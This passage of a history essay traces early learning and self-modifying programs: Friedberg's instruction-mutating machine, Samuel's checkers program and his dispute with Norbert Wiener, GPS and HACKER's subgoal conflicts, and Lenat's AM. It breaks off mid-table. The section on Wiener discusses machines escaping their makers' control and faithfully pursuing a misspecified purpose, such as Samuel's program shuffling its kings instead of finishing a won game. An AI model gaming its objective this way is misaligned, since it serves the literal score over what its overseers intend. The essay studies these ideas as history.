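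The makers accepted part of this. According to Minsky, their second paper partly attributed the early results to the mesa phenomenon, because a machine that changed one instruction at a time took steps that were too small. If a search replaces one randomly chosen instruction at a time, it needs about 300 replacements on average to change all 64 locations, whereas drawing a fresh program replaces them all in one step. Until then, each program shares much of its code with the ones before it and will often fail for the same reason. Small steps could therefore account for much of the slowdown even if the scores did no harm.

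The main disagreement was over the improved machine. Minsky thought every improvement could be interpreted as just enlarging the steps, which made the search more random and so brought its results closer to chance. He wanted to see at least some results better than chance before anyone said the learning mechanism worked.

He was right on the practical question. If the scores had carried much useful information, some version of the machine should have beaten random choice, but the improvements he reviewed only brought it nearly level. Priming, if anything, makes the record look worse. Putting useful instructions in place gives the machine part of the answer, so it should have beaten chance easily. It is hard to see how this enlarges the steps of a search, as Minsky's interpretation requires.

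His explanation is less convincing for the comparison the makers relied on. Larger steps can explain why the later machines did better than the earlier ones, but not why machines with scores did better than machines without them, unless the scores also affected how far a machine moved at each step. The two sides were judging the machine against different baselines. Scoring probably helped Friedberg's machine search one instruction at a time, but that search was probably still slower than drawing whole programs at random.

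The results support the mesa explanation better than they support the claim about credit. The toy example shows that single-instruction scores can favour the wrong instruction, but the comparison runs suggest that these scores did more good than harm in Herman. The most direct test of the claim would have been to give credit to groups of instructions and leave everything else unchanged. The success with divided problems gives Minsky's view some support, but it doesn't test the claim directly because that method didn't use credit.

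The difficulty is much greater for instructions than for numerical weights. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the same years, adjusted the weights in its evaluation function, where a small change usually has a small effect. EURISKO later had a problem closer to Friedberg's when it made small edits to Lisp code.

Later researchers who evolved programs mostly stopped trying to grade single instructions. John Koza, who in October 1987 made his first run of what became known as genetic programming, kept a population of programs, scored each one as a unit and made new programs by recombining pieces of the better ones. His programs were tree-shaped, so an exchanged piece could be a complete expression whose parts already worked together, and he regarded reusable subroutines as essential for larger problems. This answers Minsky's point about groups fairly directly, although a piece that is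 useful in one program may still be useless in another. Banzhaf and colleagues credited the method with beating the best human-written programs on several difficult engineering problems, but they conceded in 1998 that no such system could take an arbitrary problem and produce the code for it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) objected more harshly that most existing systems did not even allow loops or recursion (a procedure calling itself), and so ignored a main reason for searching among programs. Herman did allow loops, because its instructions could jump anywhere in the program.

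## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Norbert Wiener

While Friedberg's machine was altering its instructions blindly, Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that learned by adjusting the weights in its evaluation function. He described it in July 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reporting that after 8 or 10 hours of play a computer could learn to play better than the person who had programmed it. This was a low standard, because the programmer was, as Samuel wrote in the 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, "not a very good checker player".

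Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took Samuel's checkers program as evidence that learning machines escape their makers' control. Samuel disagreed, though his own papers contain some of the best evidence for Wiener's view.

### How the program chose a move

The program worked out its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. Each move by either side is one ply. It then scored the positions at the end of each sequence and worked backward, assuming it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest, a procedure called minimax. If move A allows replies leading to scores of +8 and −3, while move B allows +2 and +1, the program chooses B, because a competent opponent would answer A with the reply worth −3.

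The program normally searched at least three plies deep. It searched further when a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading. It stopped at 20 plies, when it ran out of memory. Samuel usually limited the program to about 30 seconds a move.

The score was a sum of board features, such as how many squares a player could move to, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel called this sum a scoring polynomial. He did not let the learning procedure change the main term, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the program's task. If its sign were reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

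### Rote learning and the sense of direction

The simplest way for the program to learn was to save positions together with their scores. The score of a saved position already reflected a search of, say, three plies. If the program met that position again at the end of another three-ply search, it got the benefit of looking six plies ahead while searching only three. It could then save the new score and build on it in later games.

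To keep the store manageable, Samuel gave each position an age, which rose at intervals and halved whenever the program used the position. The program deleted any position whose age passed a limit. By 1959 its tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played openings well and recognized most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that a significantly better middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions.

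Saved scores also caused a problem in positions the program had already won. Two kings almost always beat one, so a program that has stored all such positions has a winning score for each of them. Every move then leads to another won position, even if it only shuffles the kings around. Because the scores don't favour the move that finishes the game, the program can keep moving its kings indefinitely.

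Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing the size of a score for every ply it passed through on its way back up the search tree. If a win is worth 1,000 points and each ply takes off one point, a win five plies away is worth 995 and a win fifteen plies away is worth 985, so the program chooses the quicker win. The same rule makes it delay a loss, because a loss fifteen plies away scores −985, which is better than −995 for a loss five plies away.

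Samuel wrote that several early attempts at learning had failed because he had not properly allowed for this "direction sense". The two kings are his illustration, not a record of a particular game, so it is unclear how often the program wandered in exactly this way. It wandered because the score measured whether a position was won, while Samuel wanted the program to go on and win the game.

### Alpha, Beta and one weight adjustment

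Storing positions takes a lot of room, so Samuel also tried to make the program keep only general lessons. After some unsuccessful attempts, he divided it into two players. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta took over Alpha's scoring system. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero. Samuel intended this drastic step to free Alpha from traps like the one at 52 in the digit search.

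Alpha could learn at almost every move, without waiting for the end of a game. It saved the score of a position and, at its next move, compared it with the score it got by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the position had apparently been better than its score, so the terms that had counted in its favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. Learning from these comparisons during the game gave the program a partial answer to the credit assignment problem.

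For each term, Alpha kept a correlation coefficient C, a number between −1 and +1 that recorded how well the term's sign had matched the sign of delta. Alpha changed C to C − (C − 1)/N when the signs agreed and to C − (C + 1)/N when they did not, where N was roughly the number of times the program had used the term. The term with the largest coefficient got the maximum weight. For each other term, the program divided the largest coefficient by that term's coefficient, dropped the fraction to get a whole number n, and set the weight to the maximum weight divided by 2ⁿ.

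In an example adjustment with invented numbers, only two terms are active, the sides are level in pieces, and N and the maximum weight are both 16. Alpha scores the position at 8. At its next move, the look-ahead score is 20, so delta is +12.

| | Term A | Term B |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the board | +1 | −2 |
| Coefficient before | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Weight before | 16 | 4 |
| Contribution before | +16 | −8 |
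| Coefficient after | 0.4375 | 0.125 |
| Weight after | 16 | 2 |
| Contribution after | +16 | −4 |

Term A has the same sign as delta, so its coefficient rises by 0.60/16. Term B has the opposite sign, so its coefficient falls by 1.20/16. The ratio of A's coefficient to B's rises from 2 to 3.5, so n goes from 2 to 3 and B's weight halves. With the new weights, the earlier position scores 12 instead of 8, which is closer to the 20 that Alpha found by looking ahead.

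Alpha could also change which terms it used. Samuel supplied 38 terms, of which 16 were active at any time. After each move, the active term with the lowest coefficient got a mark against it. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of the list took its place. The program could not invent new terms. Samuel had based many of them on ideas that checkers experts use, but he had found others "more or less by accident".

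### Unstable weights and weak opponents

In the early experiments the weights swung back and forth. In the example above, the old position scored 8 under the old weights and 12 under the new ones. If Alpha keeps the 8 and compares it with a later score calculated under the new weights, delta will include a rise of 4 that has nothing to do with the game. Alpha then corrects its weights in response to its own previous correction. Samuel compared the result to the oscillations in an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. He fixed the problem by recalculating the saved score after each change of weights, and remarked that this might seem a trivial point.

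New terms caused a different kind of swing. After a single move, a new term has matched delta either every time or never, so its coefficient is +1 or −1, and a term at +1 immediately ranks highest. Samuel had the program treat each new term as if it had already been used 16 times and shown no correlation, so one agreement raises its coefficient only to 1/16.

Neither repair made the weights settle quickly. In a test of 28 games with both in place, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. Two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so Alpha now rewarded something it had earlier penalized, or the reverse. Samuel took these figures from lists the program printed as it played, which makes them much better evidence than a recollection.

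Poor play by the opponent also distorted the program's learning. Samuel had assumed that a positive delta meant Alpha had undervalued its earlier position, but the score also rose when Alpha had valued the position correctly and the opponent then blundered. In the example, term A would gain credit for the opponent's mistake. This was hard to avoid early in self-play, since Beta was a beginner too. Samuel therefore made smaller changes when delta was positive than when it was negative, because a drop in the score was more likely to come from Alpha's own error.

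### The game against Robert Nealey

The program's reputation rests largely on one game in 1962. The editors of an anthology on artificial intelligence had asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game, and he arranged a match against Robert Nealey, a nearly blind checkers player from Connecticut, which the program won. IBM's research newsletter described Nealey as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players".

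Nealey was neither a master nor the Connecticut champion at the time of the game, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the creators of the champion checkers program Chinook. Nealey won the Connecticut title in 1966, four years after the game. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, put his highest rank at the class below master. IBM's later *The games that helped AI evolve* more carefully calls him a "self-described" master.

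Schaeffer analysed the surviving moves with Chinook and found that the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he took the last guard off his back row and let the program get a king. Nine moves later the program weakened its own back row. In his notes, Samuel called this a master stroke that made the win certain, but by Chinook's analysis it was a blunder that gave Nealey a chance to draw, which he missed. After losing, Nealey said the machine had "played a perfect ending without one misstep".

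Schaeffer and Lake call Nealey's losing move trivial and suggest that he may not have taken the machine seriously. That is a little harsh, since a hobbyist reports on brainwagon that his own checkers engine, searching 18 plies ahead, rated the same move best. He put this down to a weak evaluation function that gave no bonus for guarding the back row. Chinook needed only 11 plies to find the forced loss, but it had databases of solved endings. Still, Nealey broke the principle of guarding the back row, which experienced players know without any searching.

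Nealey played the program again the following year in six games by mail, winning one and drawing five. Around 1965 the program also played the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury. Schaeffer and Lake report that it lost all eight games, four to each. In his sequel paper, Samuel mentions only Hellman, who won four games by mail but drew a hurried game played in person.

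People still believed that computers had mastered checkers. Schaeffer recalls asking a Canadian funding official in 1992 why the agency had turned down his checkers research. "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" the official replied. Samuel was not to blame for the misconception. In private letters he apologized for it and admitted that he did not know how to make the program good enough to face a world champion.

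### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener was writing before the Nealey game, and his argument needed only a program that could beat its own author. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put into it. Wiener thought this belief led people to conclude that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He granted that we may be able to understand any machine in principle, but argued that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it is doing. People may then step in too late, like a driver with working brakes who reacts too slowly to avoid a wall.

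Wiener's main example was checkers. He wrote that programs that learned could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and that people who had played against them reported originality in the programs' tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

He then turned to machines that pursue the wrong purpose. He expected learning machines to help decide when to launch weapons, and since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. Wiener compared these machines to the magic in stories such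 as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He said that a machine has no will and that, except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", which is close to Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either those its programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will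 is an illusion.

### Testing the two claims on the checkers program

Samuel's papers support much of what Wiener wrote about understanding. Samuel gave the program a list of terms without knowing their correct weights or even their signs, and he could hardly have predicted which of 20 terms would be in the lead at a given point. The sequel supports Wiener more strongly, because the program's heuristics affected one another so much that Samuel thought a definitive set of experiments "virtually impossible of attainment". He had to change many things at once and then "somehow conclude" whether the program had improved.

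The checkers program gives much less support to the claim about control. Samuel could inspect the leading terms, stop the learning or restore an earlier set of weights by hand, and he traced each of the faults above to a specific cause. The danger Wiener described arises when a machine acts too quickly for anyone to intervene and its actions cannot be undone. In checkers, a programmer can take a month to find a fault without any harm being done. Wiener also overstated the program's originality. By 1967 Samuel had found that learning by generalization soon reached a plateau, which he blamed on the man-made list of terms, and he had made no progress in getting the program to create its own terms.

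The two kings are a small but clear example of Wiener's point about purposes. A program that collects winning scores without ever finishing the game is following the purpose put into it, which was not quite the one Samuel had in mind. Give-away checkers is a starker example, though only a hypothetical one.

Samuel was right about where the faults came from. Each followed from a rule he had written, and nothing in his account requires the program to have a will. But his claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true only in a loose sense, because nobody put in the final weights. They came from Samuel's rules and the games the program played.

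Samuel's statement about intentions is weaker, because he did not intend the kings to wander. Calling the wandering a subsidiary intention derived from his rules would mean that the author of a rule intends all its consequences, including those that would dismay the author. That comes close to the fallacy Turing had found in Lovelace's objection.

The remark about genies also fails to answer Wiener. The magic in his stories is dangerous because it grants exactly what people ask for. A machine that does only what its rules specify is therefore the kind he worried about, so Samuel's main premise supports Wiener's warning more than it rebuts it.

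Samuel has the better case on Wiener's more dramatic claim. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up ruling their masters, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He also thought that more capable machines brought the world closer to the machine takeover that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had predicted. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, press coverage presented Wiener as a better-educated Butler. The checkers program became more skilful without becoming less obedient. It could not alter the term for piece advantage, so its goal was the same after thousands of moves as at the start. One checkers program cannot show that far more capable machines would also stay obedient, but Wiener's only argument that they wouldn't was an analogy with human slaves.

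Neither man changed his position. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, insisted that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Wiener discussed the checkers program again in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) drafted comments on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that this was still true, and preferred the paper to Wiener's later warnings, which he called an "almost paranoid obsession" based on largely unjustified fears. Building a badly chosen purpose into a machine that carries it out faithfully would seem to be one of those shortcomings.

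## The General Problem Solver and HACKER: subgoals that undo one another

Samuel's program could only play checkers. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had made the Logic Theorist, wanted one method for problems of every kind. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is an early account of their attempt, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which broke a problem into subproblems and dealt with them one at a time. HACKER, which Gerald Sussman wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1970s, did the same and also repaired its own procedures when they failed.

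Solving subproblems one at a time is sensible as long as solving the second does not undo the solution to the first. This condition can fail even in a problem with only three toy blocks.

### How GPS chose a step

To give GPS a task, a user had to describe it in a set form. Objects are the situations that can arise, such as formulas or positions in a puzzle, and operators are the permitted steps from one object to another. Differences are the ways an object can fail to match the goal. A table of connections lists the operators that may reduce each difference, and an ordering ranks the differences by difficulty. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents the table and the ordering for one version of the program.

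GPS used this description for means-ends analysis, comparing the present state with the goal and choosing an operator to reduce the difference. It started with the hardest difference and looked up an operator for it in the table. If the operator did not yet fit the object, GPS treated changing the object to fit as a subproblem and applied the same method to it.

The teaching page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a short run in which GPS had to turn the logic expression R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, where ∧ means "and". Three operators are relevant here: one swaps the two sides of an ∧ or an ∨, another exchanges A → B and ¬A ∨ B, and the third exchanges A ∨ B and ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B).

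| Formula | Difference from the goal | What GPS did |
|---|---|---|
| R ∧ (¬P → Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swapped the sides of ∧ |
| (¬P → Q) ∧ R | The left half has → where the goal has ∨ | Replaced → with ∨ |
| (P ∨ Q) ∧ R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swapped the sides of ∨ |
| (Q ∨ P) ∧ R | None | Stopped |

The second line took two attempts. GPS first tried the operator that changes an ∧ into an ∨. The left half contained no ∧, so GPS would have had to replace the → with one, and replacing a connective was the same difficulty it was trying to remove. It rejected this subproblem as "no easier" than the one it came from and applied the other operator, which gave ¬¬P ∨ Q, or P ∨ Q.

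The rule that a subproblem must be easier than its parent keeps the program from looping, but it is a heuristic and can also reject a detour that would have worked.

The ordering of differences depends on a stronger assumption, that removing an easy difference will not bring back a hard one. The Tower of Hanoi satisfies this assumption. The player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. If the largest disc counts as the hardest difference, GPS starts with that disc and finds the smaller ones in the way. Moving them is an easier subproblem, and once the largest disc is in place, no later move needs to disturb it. With three discs, the solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible.

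Solving a problem by reducing differences works less well for a river-crossing puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The obvious difference to reduce is the number of people who still have to cross, but halfway through the shortest solution two people must row back, although one would be enough to return the boat. A program that measures progress only by that number would have no basis for choosing this move.

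### Eleven kinds of task

In *GPS* (1969), a book revised from a 1966 thesis, George Ernst and Newell examined how general the program was by giving it eleven kinds of task. Seven were puzzles: missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, a father and two sons crossing a river, a monkey trying to reach bananas, turning three coins to the same face, measuring water with jugs, and the bridges of Königsberg. The other four were symbolic integration, proving a theorem in logic, parsing a sentence, and continuing a series of letters.

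Unlike the other puzzles, the bridges puzzle has no solution. It asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once, and Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. If each uncrossed bridge counts as a difference, a program can remove six of the seven and seem almost finished, but means-ends analysis cannot show that one will always remain. Euler's proof counts the bridges that meet at each piece of land. This counting is not a step in any walk, so GPS could not find the proof by searching for a route.

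The tasks were small, and the same problem-solving core had to handle all of them, but a person still had to supply the objects, operators and differences for each one. This considerably weakens the claim of generality, because a good choice of differences can provide most of the solution, as the largest-disc-first ordering does in the Tower of Hanoi.

In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1959), Newell, Shaw and Simon had proposed that GPS find its own differences by treating the choice as another problem. The objects would be sets of differences, and the operators would alter a set until it was good enough. A good set would exclude differences that no operator affects, because GPS could never reduce them, and differences that every operator affects, because they would not help it choose an operator.

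This would have made GPS a self-modifying program at a fairly deep level, because the differences guide every other choice. The plan seems never to have been implemented. In the 1969 book, a person still had to give GPS its differences, and eight years later Banerji and Ernst (1977), in *A Theory for the Complete Mechanization of a GPS-Type Problem Solver*, were still working on how a machine might carry out the whole process.

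### Writing a plan, running it and repairing it

HACKER did change its own code. Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report*, started from the observation that programmers seldom begin with nothing and usually patch a program that almost does what they need. Under good conditions, he wrote, creating a program "can be viewed as debugging an existing program".

HACKER worked in a simulated world of blocks on a table, with a hand that could lift one block at a time. A built-in command called PUTON placed one block on another, or produced an error if something was in the way. HACKER began with one short procedure for getting one block onto another. This procedure ran PUTON, and an attached comment listed the prerequisites. The block to be moved had to have a clear top, and the block below had to have room for it.

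In Sussman's first example, C stands on A, B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to get A onto B. HACKER runs its procedure, and PUTON stops with the error that C is on A. HACKER traces back to the comment, finds that the first prerequisite is false, and adds code to clear the block before moving it. It has no procedure for clearing a block, so it writes one from the definition of "clear" (nothing stands on the block). The new procedure moves each block on top somewhere else. HACKER puts C on the table and A on B, and keeps the improved code. The new procedure also works for taller piles, because clearing a block can involve first clearing the one above it.

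HACKER handled the credit assignment problem far better than Friedberg's machine did. The only feedback Friedberg's Learner received was that a program of 64 instructions had failed, whereas HACKER received an error that identified the unmet condition, and its comments recorded what each piece of code was for. For this to work, Sussman had to build a world in which every relevant condition had a name. He kept facts about blocks separate from general coding tricks, and hoped that perhaps 50 tricks would cover almost all programming knowledge.

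He also described a repair that needed a further repair. The goal is to have both A and B on C. The program puts A in the middle of C, which leaves no room for B, so HACKER adds a step that pushes A to the edge. The patch works, but it moves A twice in a row. HACKER checks for such double moves because the block should have gone to the right place the first time. After the run, it edits the original step so that A goes straight to the edge.

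It is unclear how much of this the program did by itself at that point. In January 1973 Sussman wrote that HACKER showed "signs of life", but that the debugging knowledge behind this last example was "not yet coded". His thesis that August, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), presented a fuller system. It stored its procedures in an "Answer Library", indexed by the type of problem they solved, and its performance improved with practice. It also classified its bugs. In one type, which Sussman named "prerequisite clobbers brother goal", preparing for one subgoal undoes another that the program has already achieved. HACKER changed only the procedures it wrote for its tasks, using knowledge about writing and repairing them that Sussman had supplied.

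### Three blocks

The tower example in the progress report shows this type of bug. HACKER has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. The first version of its code puts A on B and then tries to put B on C. It must take A off again before it can move B.

To prevent this, HACKER marks the result of each completed subgoal as protected, and PUTON rejects any move that would destroy it. Here PUTON reports a protection violation. HACKER finds that no other way of clearing B would help, so it reverses the two steps, putting B onto C before putting A onto B. Sussman described the resulting program as correct.

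The reordered program is correct if all three blocks start on the table. But in Sussman's first example, C starts on A. The program puts B on C, and to move A next, it must first take off B and then C. Taking B off C violates the protection on B. The original order moves C to the table and puts A on B, which leaves B stuck under A. Both orders fail, so HACKER's repair for the tower cannot help.

If the program ignores the protection and simply achieves again whatever it has undone, it does get there in the end.

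| Approach | Moves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 5 |
| B on C first | B to C, B to table, C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 7 |
| Interleaved | C to table, B to C, A to B | 3 |

The first move in the three-move plan clears A, which the first subgoal requires. The second puts B on C, and the third completes the first subgoal. A program that completes one subgoal before starting the other cannot produce this plan.

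Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly. Some credit its discovery to Allen Brown, another student at MIT. Sussman's progress report contains the problem's starting position in one example and its goal in another, but does not combine them.

Tate (1974), in *Interacting Goals*, was more exact about the anomaly than people who describe it as a problem that HACKER could not solve. He compared HACKER with STRIPS, a planner built for the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute. Both programs could avoid conflicts between top-level goals only by finding a suitable order for the goals and suitable steps for each. But both could also repeat an attempt after an interaction, so they could handle cases where a goal that had been undone could still be achieved. He added that STRIPS often produced longer plans than necessary when it did this. He returned to the subject in *Interacting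 Goals* (1975), where he set out the problem with C on A.

By this reasoning HACKER should have built the tower with wasted moves, but Tate was describing what the program's design allowed, not reporting a run. Nau (1993) likewise attributed interest in the anomaly to the quality of the best plan earlier planners could find for it. Cardiff University's *Blocks World* lists HACKER among the programs that worked on subproblems simultaneously. This is hard to reconcile with Tate's account, which groups HACKER with the planners that needed a good ordering of subproblems.

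### How hard the problem really is

Tate considered solving this by searching every possible interleaving of the goals and subgoals. With three blocks this is easy. Putting A on B takes two steps, moving C to the table and then moving A onto B. Putting B on C takes only one, moving B onto C. That step can go before, between or after the other two, and only the middle position works. But the number of choices rises quickly with longer lists. Two lists of ten steps can be interleaved in 184,756 ways.

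Another remedy is to tidy the finished plan by deleting steps that cancel each other, as Cardiff University's page does. In the five-move plan, A goes from the table to B and back to the table, so both moves can be deleted. In the seven-move plan, B makes such a round trip at the start and A makes one later. Each plan shrinks to the same three moves. HACKER checked for double moves in the example with A and B on C, but its repair there only changed where it put a block. Here it would have to delete a step that achieved one of the stated goals and check that the plan still worked.

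The anomaly also arises partly from how the goal is stated. HACKER's goal included A on B and B on C but omitted C on the table, which a person stacking blocks would hardly think to mention. If that subgoal is added and comes first, the program can put C on the table, B on C, and A on B without undoing any earlier step. GPS could have done the same with an ordering that ranked the lowest block as the hardest difference, much like the largest disc in the Tower of Hanoi.

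Later theory supports the view that this kind of interaction is not the main difficulty. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every case as the number of blocks grows. The difficulty comes from what they called deadlocks, not from interactions like Sussman's anomaly. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to exchange A and C. Neither block can move to its final position until the other has moved, so one must go onto the table temporarily. When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to choose the fewest blocks to set aside. Gupta and Nau found that without deadlocks, simple hill-climbing easily finds the shortest plan.

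That result is about blocks, where towers should obviously be built from the bottom up. It is less reassuring for someone designing a general planner, which must handle tasks where nobody has worked out the right order.

### Sussman's defence of bugs

By 1974 Sussman was arguing that bugs are a normal product of sound general methods and that making and removing them is part of solving any complicated problem, so he did not think failures of this sort counted against his method. Others at MIT shared his interest in bugs. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, addressed to the Pentagon's research agency, followed its section on HACKER with one on procedures "and their likely bugs".

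The blocks illustrate the case for this view. "To achieve two things, achieve one and then the other" is a good rule because most pairs of goals don't interfere. Checking every possible interaction in advance would be slow, given the number of interleavings. It is often faster to treat the goals as independent, notice when they are not, and repair the plan. The error also helps with the repair because it identifies the assumption that failed.

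This works, though, only if the program can detect the failure and has a suitable repair. In the anomaly, HACKER meets only the first requirement. Its protection marks expose the conflict in both orders, but swapping the steps does not fix it, and a program that resorts to repeating its work produces a plan that succeeds but wastes moves. Sussman's argument is a sound defence of trying simple methods first, but it does not show that a fixed stock of repairs will be enough.

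### McDermott's complaint about names

Drew McDermott had worked with Sussman on CONNIVER, the programming language in which Sussman wrote HACKER. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that researchers misled themselves by using "wishful mnemonics", naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. If a programmer calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, both the programmer and other readers may assume that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

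GPS was one of his examples. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused much needless excitement about a program that solved puzzles, and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" as a more honest one. The proposed name is a fair description of means-ends analysis, because GPS used particular features in which two objects differed to guide its search.

Newell and his colleagues used GPS to test whether one method could serve many tasks, and the full title of the 1969 book calls GPS "a case study in generality". The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in a memoir of Newell, describes his later work as an effort to identify and overcome the limitations that kept GPS and its contemporaries from becoming a general theory of mind. That effort led to Soar, a successor to GPS.

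This clears Newell of carelessness, but it doesn't fully answer McDermott. The program's name made generality sound like a result rather than a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, and the program had that name a decade before the book on the eleven tasks appeared. People who heard only the name couldn't have known that a person had to choose the differences each time.

McDermott's criticism applies to HACKER at least as well. Sussman wrote that PUTON "gets angry" when it returns an error, and that HACKER "realizes" and "reasons", but he also printed much of the code, so readers can see what those words stood for. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, singles out another of McDermott's targets, the researcher who treats finding the faults in one version of a program as equivalent to writing the next. The progress report comes close to this when it describes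 repairs made by debugging code that did not yet exist, though Sussman admitted this on the last page. McDermott said that he made such mistakes himself, and closed by conceding that most AI researchers were responsible people who did good work.

Names also affect how surprising a program seems. HACKER's central command was ACHIEVE, and it sounds paradoxical that a program told to achieve two things would undo the first while working on the second. If the command had been called "run the steps for each item in the list", nobody would have expected the first item to still be true when the second was finished.

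## AM: mathematical discoveries its author did not expect, and the argument over who made them

Names mattered even more for AM, which proposed mathematical concepts and left a person to recognize them. Douglas Lenat wrote the program as a doctoral student at Stanford University. In his thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) explained that it had no problem to solve and just kept working on whatever its rules rated as most interesting. Starting from simple facts about sets, it arrived at numbers, multiplication, primes and two famous statements about primes. Lenat found it "rather surprising" that AM got as far as numbers, and some of its later proposals were new to him.

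### Concepts, heuristics and the agenda

AM began with 115 concepts, such as equality, union and deletion. Each was a record with about 25 fields, which Lenat called facets, including its definition, examples, generalizations and worth. Most facets were blank at first, and AM's task was to fill them in. It used about 250 heuristics to do this, to decide when to create a new concept and to choose what to try next. Lenat gave it no information about numbers or proofs.

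A couple of hundred concepts have thousands of blank facets between them, and each task took 10 or 20 seconds of computer time, so AM could try to fill only a small share of them. It kept a list of tasks, called an agenda, such as "fill in examples of sets", and attached to each task the reasons that heuristics had supplied. Each reason had a value of up to 1,000. To rank a task, AM took the square root of the sum of the squared values, then multiplied it by a weighted average of the worth of the action, the facet and the concept. Four reasons valued at 100 each therefore counted the same as one valued at 200. AM worked on the top task until it had finished the task or used up the time and memory allowed for it, then returned to the agenda.

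Lenat found that the exact formula for ranking tasks made little difference. He also had AM alternate between its top task and one picked at random. This only halved its speed, but in his view it destroyed AM's "credibility as a rational researcher" for anyone watching. One would expect half speed if the random tasks achieved nothing and did no harm, so the ranking was helping AM choose productive tasks.

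AM modified itself by adding concepts and changing their ratings. Each concept's definition was a short program in Lisp, the language of much AI research at the time, so AM was writing code. Its heuristics stayed largely as Lenat had written them.

### From equal sets to prime numbers

One of AM's early tasks was to find examples of equal sets. It found very few, and one of its heuristics proposed generalizing any concept with few examples. A small edit can generalize equality. A program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements, then repeating the process on the rest of each list until both run out. Without the comparison, the program checks only that the lists run out together, meaning they have the same length.

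In *Discovery Systems* (1986), Ken Haase, who later rebuilt part of AM at MIT, described the next step. An operation called CANONIZE took the relations "equal" and "same size" and looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. Replacing every element with the symbol T achieves this, because (A B C) and (X Y Z) both become (T T T).

These collections of Ts were AM's numbers. Joining (T T) to (T T T) gives five Ts, so union acts as addition. Replacing each T in the first collection with a copy of the second and joining the copies gives six Ts, which is multiplication. By Lenat's count, AM defined natural numbers in its 44th task and multiplication in its 57th. It later arrived at multiplication in three other ways, and because all the definitions agreed, it gave the concept a high worth.

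Another heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation. For multiplication, this led AM to divisors. In task 66, AM followed a heuristic for looking at extreme cases and collected the numbers with the fewest divisors.

| Number of divisors | Examples found | What AM did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Conjectured that there are no such numbers |
| 1 | 1 | Conjectured that 1 is the only one |
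| 2 | 24 | Found no pattern, but created a new concept |
| 3 | 11 | Found that all were perfect squares, and created a new concept |

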